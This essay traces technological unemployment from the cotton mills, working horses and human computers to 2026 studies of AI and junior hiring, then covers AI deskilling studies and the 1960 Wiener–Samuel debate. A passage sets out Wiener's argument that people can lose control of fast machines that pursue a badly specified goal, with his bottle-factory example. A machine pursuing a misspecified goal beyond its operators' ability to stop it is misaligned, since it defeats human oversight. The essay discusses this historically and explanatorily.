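If a machine halves the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, the trade must sell twice as much cloth to employ as many people as before. For a time, cotton sales grew more than enough to offset the labour saved. Employment in the industry doubled, from 168,000 in 1788 to 336,000 in 1820, although each pound of yarn took a fraction of the labour it once had. Karafiol (2025), in a post for the Cato Institute, gives the later example of Ford's assembly line, which helped cut the price of a Model T from $850 to $260. The new car owners needed garages, dealers and service stations. Karafiol grants that theory alone cannot determine whether a labour-saving machine will raise or lower employment.

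Employment in cotton doubled while the industry's average wage was collapsing, so the mechanism can create jobs and still leave workers poorer. Acemoglu and Johnson explain this by the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which determines how much an employer will pay for one. An automatic factory with a single caretaker has enormous output per worker, but a second caretaker would add almost nothing. In their account, British workers shared widely in the gains only after about 1850, as railways and heavy industry created new tasks for people, and as workers gained votes and stronger trade unions.

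The correction also assumes that people can still do the new work on terms that somebody will accept. The usual reason for thinking so is comparative advantage, another of Ricardo's ideas. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 10 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for every meal it cooks, whereas the person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the contracts to the machine and the cooking to the person. However good machines become, people will always have a comparative advantage in something.

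The principle of comparative advantage does not determine what the work it leaves for people will pay. If a machine cooks ten meals an hour and a person cooks one, a restaurant that can hire as many machines as it likes at £20 an hour will pay the person no more than £2 an hour. If the price of a machine falls to £5 an hour, the most the person can earn is 50 pence an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but nobody can live on that wage. Working horses ended up in much the same position when tractors and lorries became cheap. The principle is therefore reassuring only if people keep a comparative advantage in enough work that pays a living wage, either because machines are scarce, expensive or bad at it, or because customers insist on a human being.

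Industrial machinery met this condition easily. Mokyr and colleagues observe that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read, compute or make quick decisions. They find it "frighteningly plausible" that artificial intelligence will make this time different, but they think lasting mass unemployment is very unlikely because comparative advantage will leave most people with useful tasks. They add that governments may have to top up some workers' wages, which suggests that they do not expect every useful task to pay a living wage. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* is gloomier in its response to the same article. It argues that once machines replace brains as well as backs and hands, people can sell only their smiles and whatever brainwork nobody has yet computerized.

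### From Keynes to the automation commission

John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as lectures in 1928 and revised it in 1930, when unemployment was very high. He thought that machines were saving labour faster than people could find new uses for it, and he called the resulting unemployment "growing-pains". Over the longer run he expected people to become so rich that three hours of work a day would satisfy them.

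Keynes's forecast was a reasonable extrapolation at the time. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and Mokyr and colleagues calculate that the same trend would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2015. Hours kept falling, but much more slowly. His forecast was a mild version of what his contemporaries feared, since a fall in the need for labour means leisure if everyone works a little less, but unemployment if some people lose all their work.

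As the Depression continued, more people came to fear that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy reabsorbed them. Ewan Clague, who later headed the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, predicted this in 1935 and expected age and death to remove the surplus of older workers in time. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that the unemployment of the day had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system. Events soon supported Lonigan's view. During the Second World War, demand for labour rose and American unemployment almost vanished, although the tractors and factory machines were still there.

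The fear came back in 1961, when unemployment in the United States reached about 7 per cent and newspapers blamed automation. President Kennedy said the great domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while machines replaced men. In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that "cybernation", its term for joining computers to automatic machinery, would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since jobs would no longer be a reliable way to distribute income, it asked the government to guarantee every citizen an adequate income as a right. The memorandum was closer to present worries than anything the Luddites wrote, because it was about computers.

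A national commission set up by Congress reported on the matter in February 1966. It found that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the high unemployment mainly on slow economic growth. Output per hour had grown by about 3 per cent a year since the war, against 2 per cent in the decades before. This was an acceleration, but far short of the break with the past that the memorandum described. By the time the report appeared, tax cuts and military spending had raised demand, and unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent. The commission still thought displaced workers would need help, and it recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families.

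Critics of AI fears can fairly cite both episodes. In each, informed people blamed machines for high unemployment and expected it to last, but it ended when demand recovered. They were wrong about the cause of the unemployment and about how much the machines of their day could do. A computer in 1964 could not read an ordinary letter and posed little threat to a clerk, so the memorandum's failed prediction is weak evidence of what would happen if computers could do the clerk's whole job.

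### AI and jobs in 2026

Some of today's systems can do large parts of that job, and economists have been looking for the effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of records from the payroll company ADP that covers between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. The researchers therefore see no widespread loss of jobs.

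Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. From a starting index of 100, that is 89 against 110, a gap of 19 per cent. This gap made headlines when the update appeared in August, and it was 15 per cent a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people for these jobs, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

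The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI as a substitute, to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it as a complement, to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at the written, teachable knowledge that new graduates bring, and worse at what people learn through years of practice. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the declines, and they caution that the gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records.

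Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, put much of the blame on remote work. Junior employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, which is harder when everyone is at home, so firms that went remote have a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. A study that looks only at AI may therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

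To separate the effects of AI and remote work, they analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered alone, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires, compared with occupations that are barely exposed. When both are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

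Other evidence also suggests causes besides AI for young workers' difficulty finding jobs. The economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The article also reports a New York Fed analysis that links rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work, not AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

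This makes it hard to attribute the start of the decline to AI, but it leaves open whether AI has contributed since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work, and that remote work would not explain why the losses are concentrated where AI does the task for people. Their data also run to the middle of 2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's stop in 2025, when AI was less capable and fewer firms used it. The two explanations may also be compatible. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* proposes that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine pieces that a machine could then take over.

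*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that new jobs may also be slower to appear in the figures than lost ones, so current figures could make AI look worse for employment than it will prove to be. Lambert and Schindler see the role of remote work as a reason for optimism, because managers can learn to train young people at a distance. They write that if AI turned out to be the main cause, the remedies would have to be more dramatic.

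## Working horses and human computers: replacement that was complete

Most of the textile workers whom machinery ruined, or their children, eventually found other work. Machines replaced two other groups outright, the horses on American farms and the people who calculated for a living. Unlike the horses, the people could find other work, but their occupation disappeared so completely that its name, "computer", now means the machine.

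### Why railways created work for horses

Railways ruined the stagecoach trade almost at once. According to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833. A coach owner predicted "annihilation" in 1831. But the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

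Railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased the need for them on short ones. Morris (2007) explains in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* that nearly everything that travelled by rail needed a horse and cart at both ends, and that railway companies tended to own the largest fleets of horses in the cities. In ten large American cities, the number of teamsters, who drove the carts, grew by 328 per cent between 1870 and 1900, while the population grew by 105 per cent. On farms, horses pulled the new mechanical reapers. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

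An observer in 1900 could have used economists' argument against the "Luddite fallacy" to predict that horses would remain in demand. Canals, railways and reapers had each made horses more productive or taken over some of their tasks, and demand for horses had kept growing. After three such cases without displacement, the rule of succession gives a one in five chance that the next machine will displace horses, and the internal combustion engine then did.

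### How engines took over the farm

Motor vehicles replaced horses in cities before tractors replaced them on farms. According to Morris, cars first outnumbered horses on the streets of New York in 1912, and lorries took over carting freight in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the number of American horses and mules off farms at 3.45 million in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925. The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, sixteen years after the first petrol tractors went on sale.

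Replacing horses took longer on farms because a farm horse did many jobs and the early tractor did only a few of them. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes how manufacturers removed the obstacles one at a time.

| Farm work | What held the machine back | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing | Steam tractors weighed over 30,000 pounds and sank in wet soil | Small petrol tractors, from the 1910s |
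| Powering machines in tow | The towed machine drew its power from a wheel rolling along the ground | A shaft driven by the tractor's engine, 1922 |
| Weeding between rows of growing corn or cotton | Low, heavy tractors on large steel wheels damaged the crop | High, light "general-purpose" tractors, mid-1920s |
| Hauling | Steel wheels were slow and shook the machine | Rubber tyres, 1932 |
| All work on a one-horse farm | Tractors were too large and expensive | A small general-purpose tractor, 1934 |

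A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs. The claim accurately described the tractors of the time, but it was a poor forecast because it treated their limits as permanent.

The change was slow enough to mislead people who counted farms. These are Olmstead and Rhode's census figures, as percentages of American farms:

| | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
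|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940 most American farms still had animals and no tractor. Tractors already supplied about 65 per cent of the farms' pulling power, though, because large farms had bought them first and each tractor did the work of several horses. By then most farms no longer needed a horse for any task. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the horse population 70 per cent below its peak in 1950 and 85 per cent below it in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode count fewer than 3 million horses and mules on farms in 1960, a fall of about 89 per cent.

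### When a horse costs more than its work is worth

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why comparative advantage did not save horses from being replaced. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But it gives up 10 ton-miles for every acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

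A farmer who owns both and has three acres to plough each day should give one acre to the horse. This frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles for paying customers, so the horse's day is worth whatever they pay for those 10 ton-miles. The essay gives no prices, but invented ones show what happens as hauling gets cheaper:

| Price of hauling, per ton-mile | Value of the horse's day | Cost of feeding the horse | Farmer's daily gain from keeping it |
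|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 100 cents | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| 5 cents | 50 cents | 60 cents | −10 cents |
| 5 cents | 50 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents |
| 4 cents | 40 cents | 45 cents | −5 cents |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in every row, but when the price of hauling falls to 5 cents, the farmer is better off without it. The horse cannot keep its job by accepting lower pay, because it already works only for its feed. In the third row, cheaper feed makes the horse worth keeping, until the price of hauling falls again.

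Something like the third row actually happened. Tractors reduced the demand for feed, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. The inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Cheap horses and cheap feed kept animals competitive for years, so many studies of the period found little difference in cost between a team and a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode argue that these studies captured a temporary phase of the adjustment.

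One reader of the essay asked why cheaper feed did not protect horses from replacement indefinitely. The author replied that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, had probably not fallen with the price of hay. By 1944, according to the US Department of Agriculture, tractors were saving farmers about 760 million hours of animal care a year. Farmers also had to feed their horses on days when the horses did no work.

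The economist Wassily Leontief pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that an ordinary statistic would have hidden all this. Dividing a constant harvest by the falling number of horses would have shown the "productivity" of horses rising steadily while tractors replaced them. He gave the same warning about telephone operators, whose calls per operator would be highest when only one remained.

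### Whether people are like horses

Leontief, a Nobel laureate, compared people to horses several times. In 1983 he told a symposium that the human role as the most important factor in production would decrease just as the horse's had. He had explained why the year before, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Earlier machines had displaced human muscle, but electronic ones were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system". Chace develops the point in *Economists can be surprisingly dangerous*. People whose muscles were no longer needed could move to mental work, but horses had only muscle to offer. If machines take over mental work as well, people may be left in the horse's position.

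Leontief's warning did not come true in the years that followed. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and then came down. But forecasts that machines would end the need for horses had also failed for a long time before 1900.

Leontief himself had stated the main objection in 1979, when he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted voters to choose a shorter working week and support for family incomes, and he rejected a deliberate preference for labour-intensive methods as "Luddite medicine". Even a Cato Institute essay critical of such fears accepts that nobody could fairly call him a Luddite.

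*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) gave a longer list of differences between people and horses. People can own the machines, vote for a share of what the machines produce, and revolt if they don't get it. They can also want things that only another person can supply, such as a coach's encouragement or a live performance. Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not think unlimited human wants would be enough to protect human work, because demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900 without helping horses.

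Property, votes and revolt can protect a person's income, but they don't make that person's labour worth buying. Someone who lives on dividends from automated factories has escaped the horse's fate but still has no job. Ownership is also very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has never owned much more than 5 per cent of total wealth in any known society. As an example of a remedy, they give Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly share of its oil revenue. In 2014 each resident received $1,884, far too little to live on.

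The wish for human company creates jobs, and so does people's ability to learn new tasks. Horses also changed jobs, from the stagecoach to the station cart, but their owners had to find the new work and train them for it. People find new work for themselves and for one another, which keeps them employed as long as they can learn it before a machine does it more cheaply.

The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketched a model of that race in reply to readers. Investors can buy equipment for human workers or fully automated machines, and they put their money wherever it earns more. Let *A* measure how productive the equipped workers are and *R* how productive the automated machines are. Wages are then proportional to

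*A* × (*A*/*R*)^((1 − *α*)/*α*),

where *α* is labour's share of what the equipped workers produce, traditionally about two thirds. Better equipment raises wages. Better automated machines lower them, because investors stop equipping people. For wages to hold steady, *A* has to grow a third as fast as *R*. If *R* grows by 10 per cent a year and *A* by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in roughly 35 years. The model leaves out the wish for human company and any tax on the machines' owners, and its growth rates are guesses. It does show that people could lose this race even while their own productivity kept rising.

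### The people called computers

For more than three centuries a computer was a person who calculated. The first groups worked on astronomy and navigation. In 1758 a team in France calculated when Halley's comet would return, and was wrong by about a month. From 1767 the computers of the British *Nautical Almanac* followed written tables of instructions with blanks for the answers. Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?* compares these tables to programs. Later computers worked in insurance, surveying, statistics and artillery.

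By the early twentieth century, computing had become a career for women with degrees, as teaching and nursing were. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes Sallie Pero, who won a mathematics prize at Barnard College, earned a master's degree at Columbia and left teaching in 1915 to work as a computer for the telephone company AT&T. The biggest group was the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. According to The Christian Science Monitor, it still had more than 300 human computers in 1940, half of them using paper and pencil.

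Electronic machines quickly replaced human computers. ENIAC, completed for the US Army in 1945, could calculate the path of a shell in about 30 seconds, which took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. IBM began selling its Model 701 in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all such work. As with the horse and the tractor, the reason was economic. Once a machine could do in one hour the calculations that took a person 2,400 hours, people could not compete with it at any wage they could live on.

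Human computers' work was unusually easy to hand over to machines because managers had already reduced it to rules. In his 1950 paper, Turing described the human computer as someone who follows fixed rules and has no authority to deviate from them, and he explained the digital computer as a machine meant to do whatever such a person could do.

Some of the human computers began working with the new machines. The six women who first programmed ENIAC had calculated shell trajectories by hand for the army. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of computers at the laboratory in Virginia that became part of NASA, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to her colleagues. Gertrude Blanch, the mathematical leader of the Tables Project, went on to work for the US Air Force. But historians are more likely to record successful careers than ordinary ones, so we can infer little from these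 examples about what happened to the hundreds of clerks who had worked under Blanch.

Calculation is a mental capacity, and people can no longer earn a living by it alone. The machines that took it over had no general intelligence. The Model 701 did arithmetic without any understanding of what a comet or a shell was. A machine can therefore end a mental occupation without being close to superintelligent. The case also weakens Leontief's and Chace's distinction between muscle and mind, because machines had begun to take over mental work by 1960, and people found other mental work to do. Horses were replaced because engines took over almost everything they could do, whereas a machine that only calculates leaves people a great deal of other work.

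### The fear that machines weaken the mind

People who hand a task to a machine may also lose the ability to do it themselves. Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC, contains an early version of this worry. Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of remembering, and that they will seem wise without being so.

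Thamus was probably right about some kinds of memory, since few people who can look up a long poem learn it by heart. It is much harder to test whether readers are less wise than listeners. He also ignores what writing makes possible, such as doing long division on paper or checking a table of logarithms.

Pocket calculators revived the worry in the 1970s, and this time researchers could run experiments. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 research reports. In nearly every grade, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons got better at paper-and-pencil work. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to harm basic skills. A later review of 54 studies (Ellington, 2003) found that pupils did better when they could use calculators in both lessons and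 tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, results were mixed, but the pupils' skills had not suffered.

The reviews are good evidence that calculators do little harm to children who are still taught arithmetic. They don't show what happens to adults who stop practising a skill they already have.

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied adults of this kind, 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction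 and in the three months after.

Before they started using the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the system's prompts search less carefully without them.

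Other explanations are possible, because the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may miss more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, less than before they had the system. This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, perhaps the workload or the patients. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though a habit of attention may fade that quickly.

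*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, avoids the problem of comparing two periods by using random assignment. In the experiment, 52 software developers worked on tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz taken without the assistant, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The assistant had not made its users significantly faster. The developers who used it were failing to acquire a new skill rather than losing an old one. Those who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

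## Wiener and Samuel in 1960: can a machine exceed its maker?

The first electronic computers calculated much faster than people, but they used methods that people had worked out for them. In 1960 two experts disagreed in the journal Science about whether a machine that improves its own method could exceed its maker. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Arthur Samuel worked for IBM and had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Wiener cited programs of this kind as evidence that it could, and Samuel thought Wiener had misunderstood them.

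### The exchange in Science

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, entirely rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He wrote that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He reported that a learning program could clearly outplay its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and that people who had played against such programs found them original.

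Wiener's other argument does not require an especially intelligent machine:

1. To prevent a disaster, people must understand what a machine is doing while they can still stop it.
2. Machines often act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
3. People may therefore lose control of a machine that they could understand if they had time, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

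Wiener compared the operator of a machine he cannot interrupt to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot feel his body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people should be sure, before they start a machine they cannot interrupt, that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

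Wiener expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. In a 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines might learn more than people, and he answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He did think, however, that Samuel Butler's catastrophe, the rule of machines over people, was coming nearer. Butler's critics had dismissed it, but Wiener thought their experience was a poor guide because the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while those of 1960 did some thinking and communicating.

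Science printed Samuel's reply on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces extracts in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his claim that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". The only exception he allowed was an occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer laid down. Anyone who disagrees, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's".

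Samuel meant the second alternative to be as unacceptable as the first, but many people accept something like it. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence starts from the premise that the brain is a machine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports their argument that a person's genes supply the initial program and the rest depends on how the person absorbs what life provides. Someone who agrees with them can accept everything Samuel wrote about programs and still expect a program to equal a human being.

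Samuel's reply also does not refute Wiener's argument about control. Wiener's bottle factory has no will and ruins its owner by following instructions. If a machine's intentions are always the ones its programmer specified, it will carry out badly specified ones too.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Samuel's reply was a version of Lovelace's objection. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, Lovelace wrote that the machine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

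Turing had answered Lovelace in 1950. He asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He then considered another form of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily. He expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act in his own mind rather than to the machine. But he thought the belief that machines cannot surprise us rested on the false assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it, whereas a person can know every rule in a program and still not know what the program will do.

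He also proposed a machine that learns. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one imitating an adult's, and then educating it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. In Lovelace's terms, people would know how to order the machine to learn without knowing how to order it to do everything it later did.

### How the checkers program learned

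Samuel's program was an early and very limited machine of this kind. It looked several moves ahead, considered the opponent's replies and chose the move that led to the best position. It could rarely search to the end of the game, so it needed a way to score unfinished positions. Burck describes two learning routines, one that stored past positions and their outcomes and another that improved the scoring.

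Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, explains how such scoring works. The program gives each position points for features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, multiplies the points by weights and adds the results. Wiener mentions 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights for these three features. For two moves with invented points, the weights decide which one the program makes:

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 10:3:2 | Score at 9:4:4 |
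|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| Move B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 27 | 30 |

A program that cannot learn always uses the same weights, so an opponent who finds its weakness can exploit it every time. A learning program changes its weights based on its games. Samuel described his method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He gave the program a list of features that he thought might matter, but did not specify how much weight each should get. The program scored a position, looked ahead from it, scored what it found there and adjusted the weights to bring the two scores closer together.

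In the same paper, Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of play. According to Wiener, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable time, but Samuel, who had never been an expert, could beat it again after some instruction and practice. In October 1964, Burck reported that the program was now consistently beating Samuel. Wiener and Burck differ about who was ahead by then, but both confirm that the program had at some point become the better player.

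Samuel's program is a counterexample to the claim that a program cannot surpass the people who wrote it. Samuel put in a procedure for finding good weights, and it found weights he had not known. He had published this result a year before his letter, so he cannot have meant to deny it. He told Burck that the program used no technique unknown to people. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

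The counterexample shows only narrow superiority. Wiener pointed out that a machine can learn a game in this way only if there is an objective test of success, and checkers has a perfect one. He contrasted checkers with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning means nothing. The program's success is therefore weak evidence about tasks where people cannot agree on what counts as doing well.

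### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 Samuel wanted a good game to publish and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, as the program's opponent. The program won. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best players in the country.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind a much stronger checkers program called Chinook, examined the game in a 1997 book. In the extract reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, he writes that Nealey had not yet won the state title in 1962. Nealey won it in 1966, and no recognised master had ever held it. By Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last guard off the back row and let the program get a king, the piece that can move backwards. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake, which Samuel's notes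 call a masterstroke. Nealey missed his chance to draw and soon conceded. He wrote afterwards that no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

They played six more games by post the following year, and Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. But the story of the first game had spread, and many people came to believe that computers had mastered checkers. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding council had rejected his checkers research proposal, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" The IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Arthur Lee Samuel*, still credits the program with "championship level checkers".

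IBM had overstated the program's ability by exaggerating its opponent's. Schaeffer could correct the claim decades later because the moves were on record and a stronger program could check them. The correction does not affect the comparison with Samuel, since the program could play better than Samuel without being able to beat a master.

### Credit and ability

Who deserves credit for an achievement is a separate question from how good the achievement is. A coach deserves some of the credit when her sprinter becomes faster than she ever was, but that doesn't mean she could win the race herself. Samuel chose the goal, the features and the method of learning, so he could reasonably claim credit for his program's victories, including those over him, but this didn't help him beat it.

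A machine can also produce something that no person chose and that has little value. Burck quotes "Auto-beatnik" verses by computers that picked words at random and put them into sentence patterns. The programmers did not choose the lines, which make no sense. Similarly, mathematicians can disagree about who deserves credit for a proof found with an AI system's help while agreeing on whether it is correct.

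Samuel did have an argument connecting the two questions. He told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to require a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine needs to simulate it. He expected programs to modify their own rules and even to design more powerful machines, which resembles the start of Good's intelligence explosion. But he thought people would have to understand how to bring this about, and so they would stay on top.

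Samuel's own program counts against this. He understood machine learning very well and checkers only moderately well, and that was enough to produce a better player than himself. He could answer that understanding how to learn is a higher achievement than playing checkers. But people with that understanding can still lose to the machine at the task they taught it to learn. Chalmers also noted that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding.

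### The press and the psychology of the dispute

Burck's article in Fortune described three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that people would hold an inferior place in the world, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions. He dismissed the first, which was central to the jobs debate of the 1960s. On the second, he mostly followed Samuel and held that a machine's performance depends on "the intelligence or even genius of its preceptor". To make a computer write as well as Shakespeare, he argued, someone would have to work out and state in complete detail what makes Shakespeare good, which might take more talent than Shakespeare had. He took the third fear more seriously, but saw the warnings themselves as a sign that people would be careful.

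Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM experts said "electronic brains" were no threat. IBM had reasons to both impress and reassure people. Schaeffer writes that when the company's president arranged a demonstration of the checkers program for shareholders, he predicted that the share price would rise by fifteen points, and it did.

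Researchers tended to explain hostility to their work as an emotional reaction. Burck reports that many of them disliked the name "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, wrote a paper about this hostility, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. The bibliography in Ptak (2011) dates it to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's letter. Armer wanted to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence. He suggested that intelligent behaviour lies on a continuum, so that one can ask how far along it machines have come instead of whether they think. On this view, people can find out how far machines will go only through research, not from enthusiasm or hostility.

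Wiener also believed that emotion distorted the discussion. In *God and Golem, Inc* he described a taboo against mentioning living beings and machines together, and thought that people often used such prejudices to avoid "dangerous comparisons". Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, finds that as the boundary between people and machines blurred during that decade, writers came to see feelings, instead of intelligence, as the essence of humanity. If so, some of them had stopped arguing that humans were better at the tasks computers were learning.

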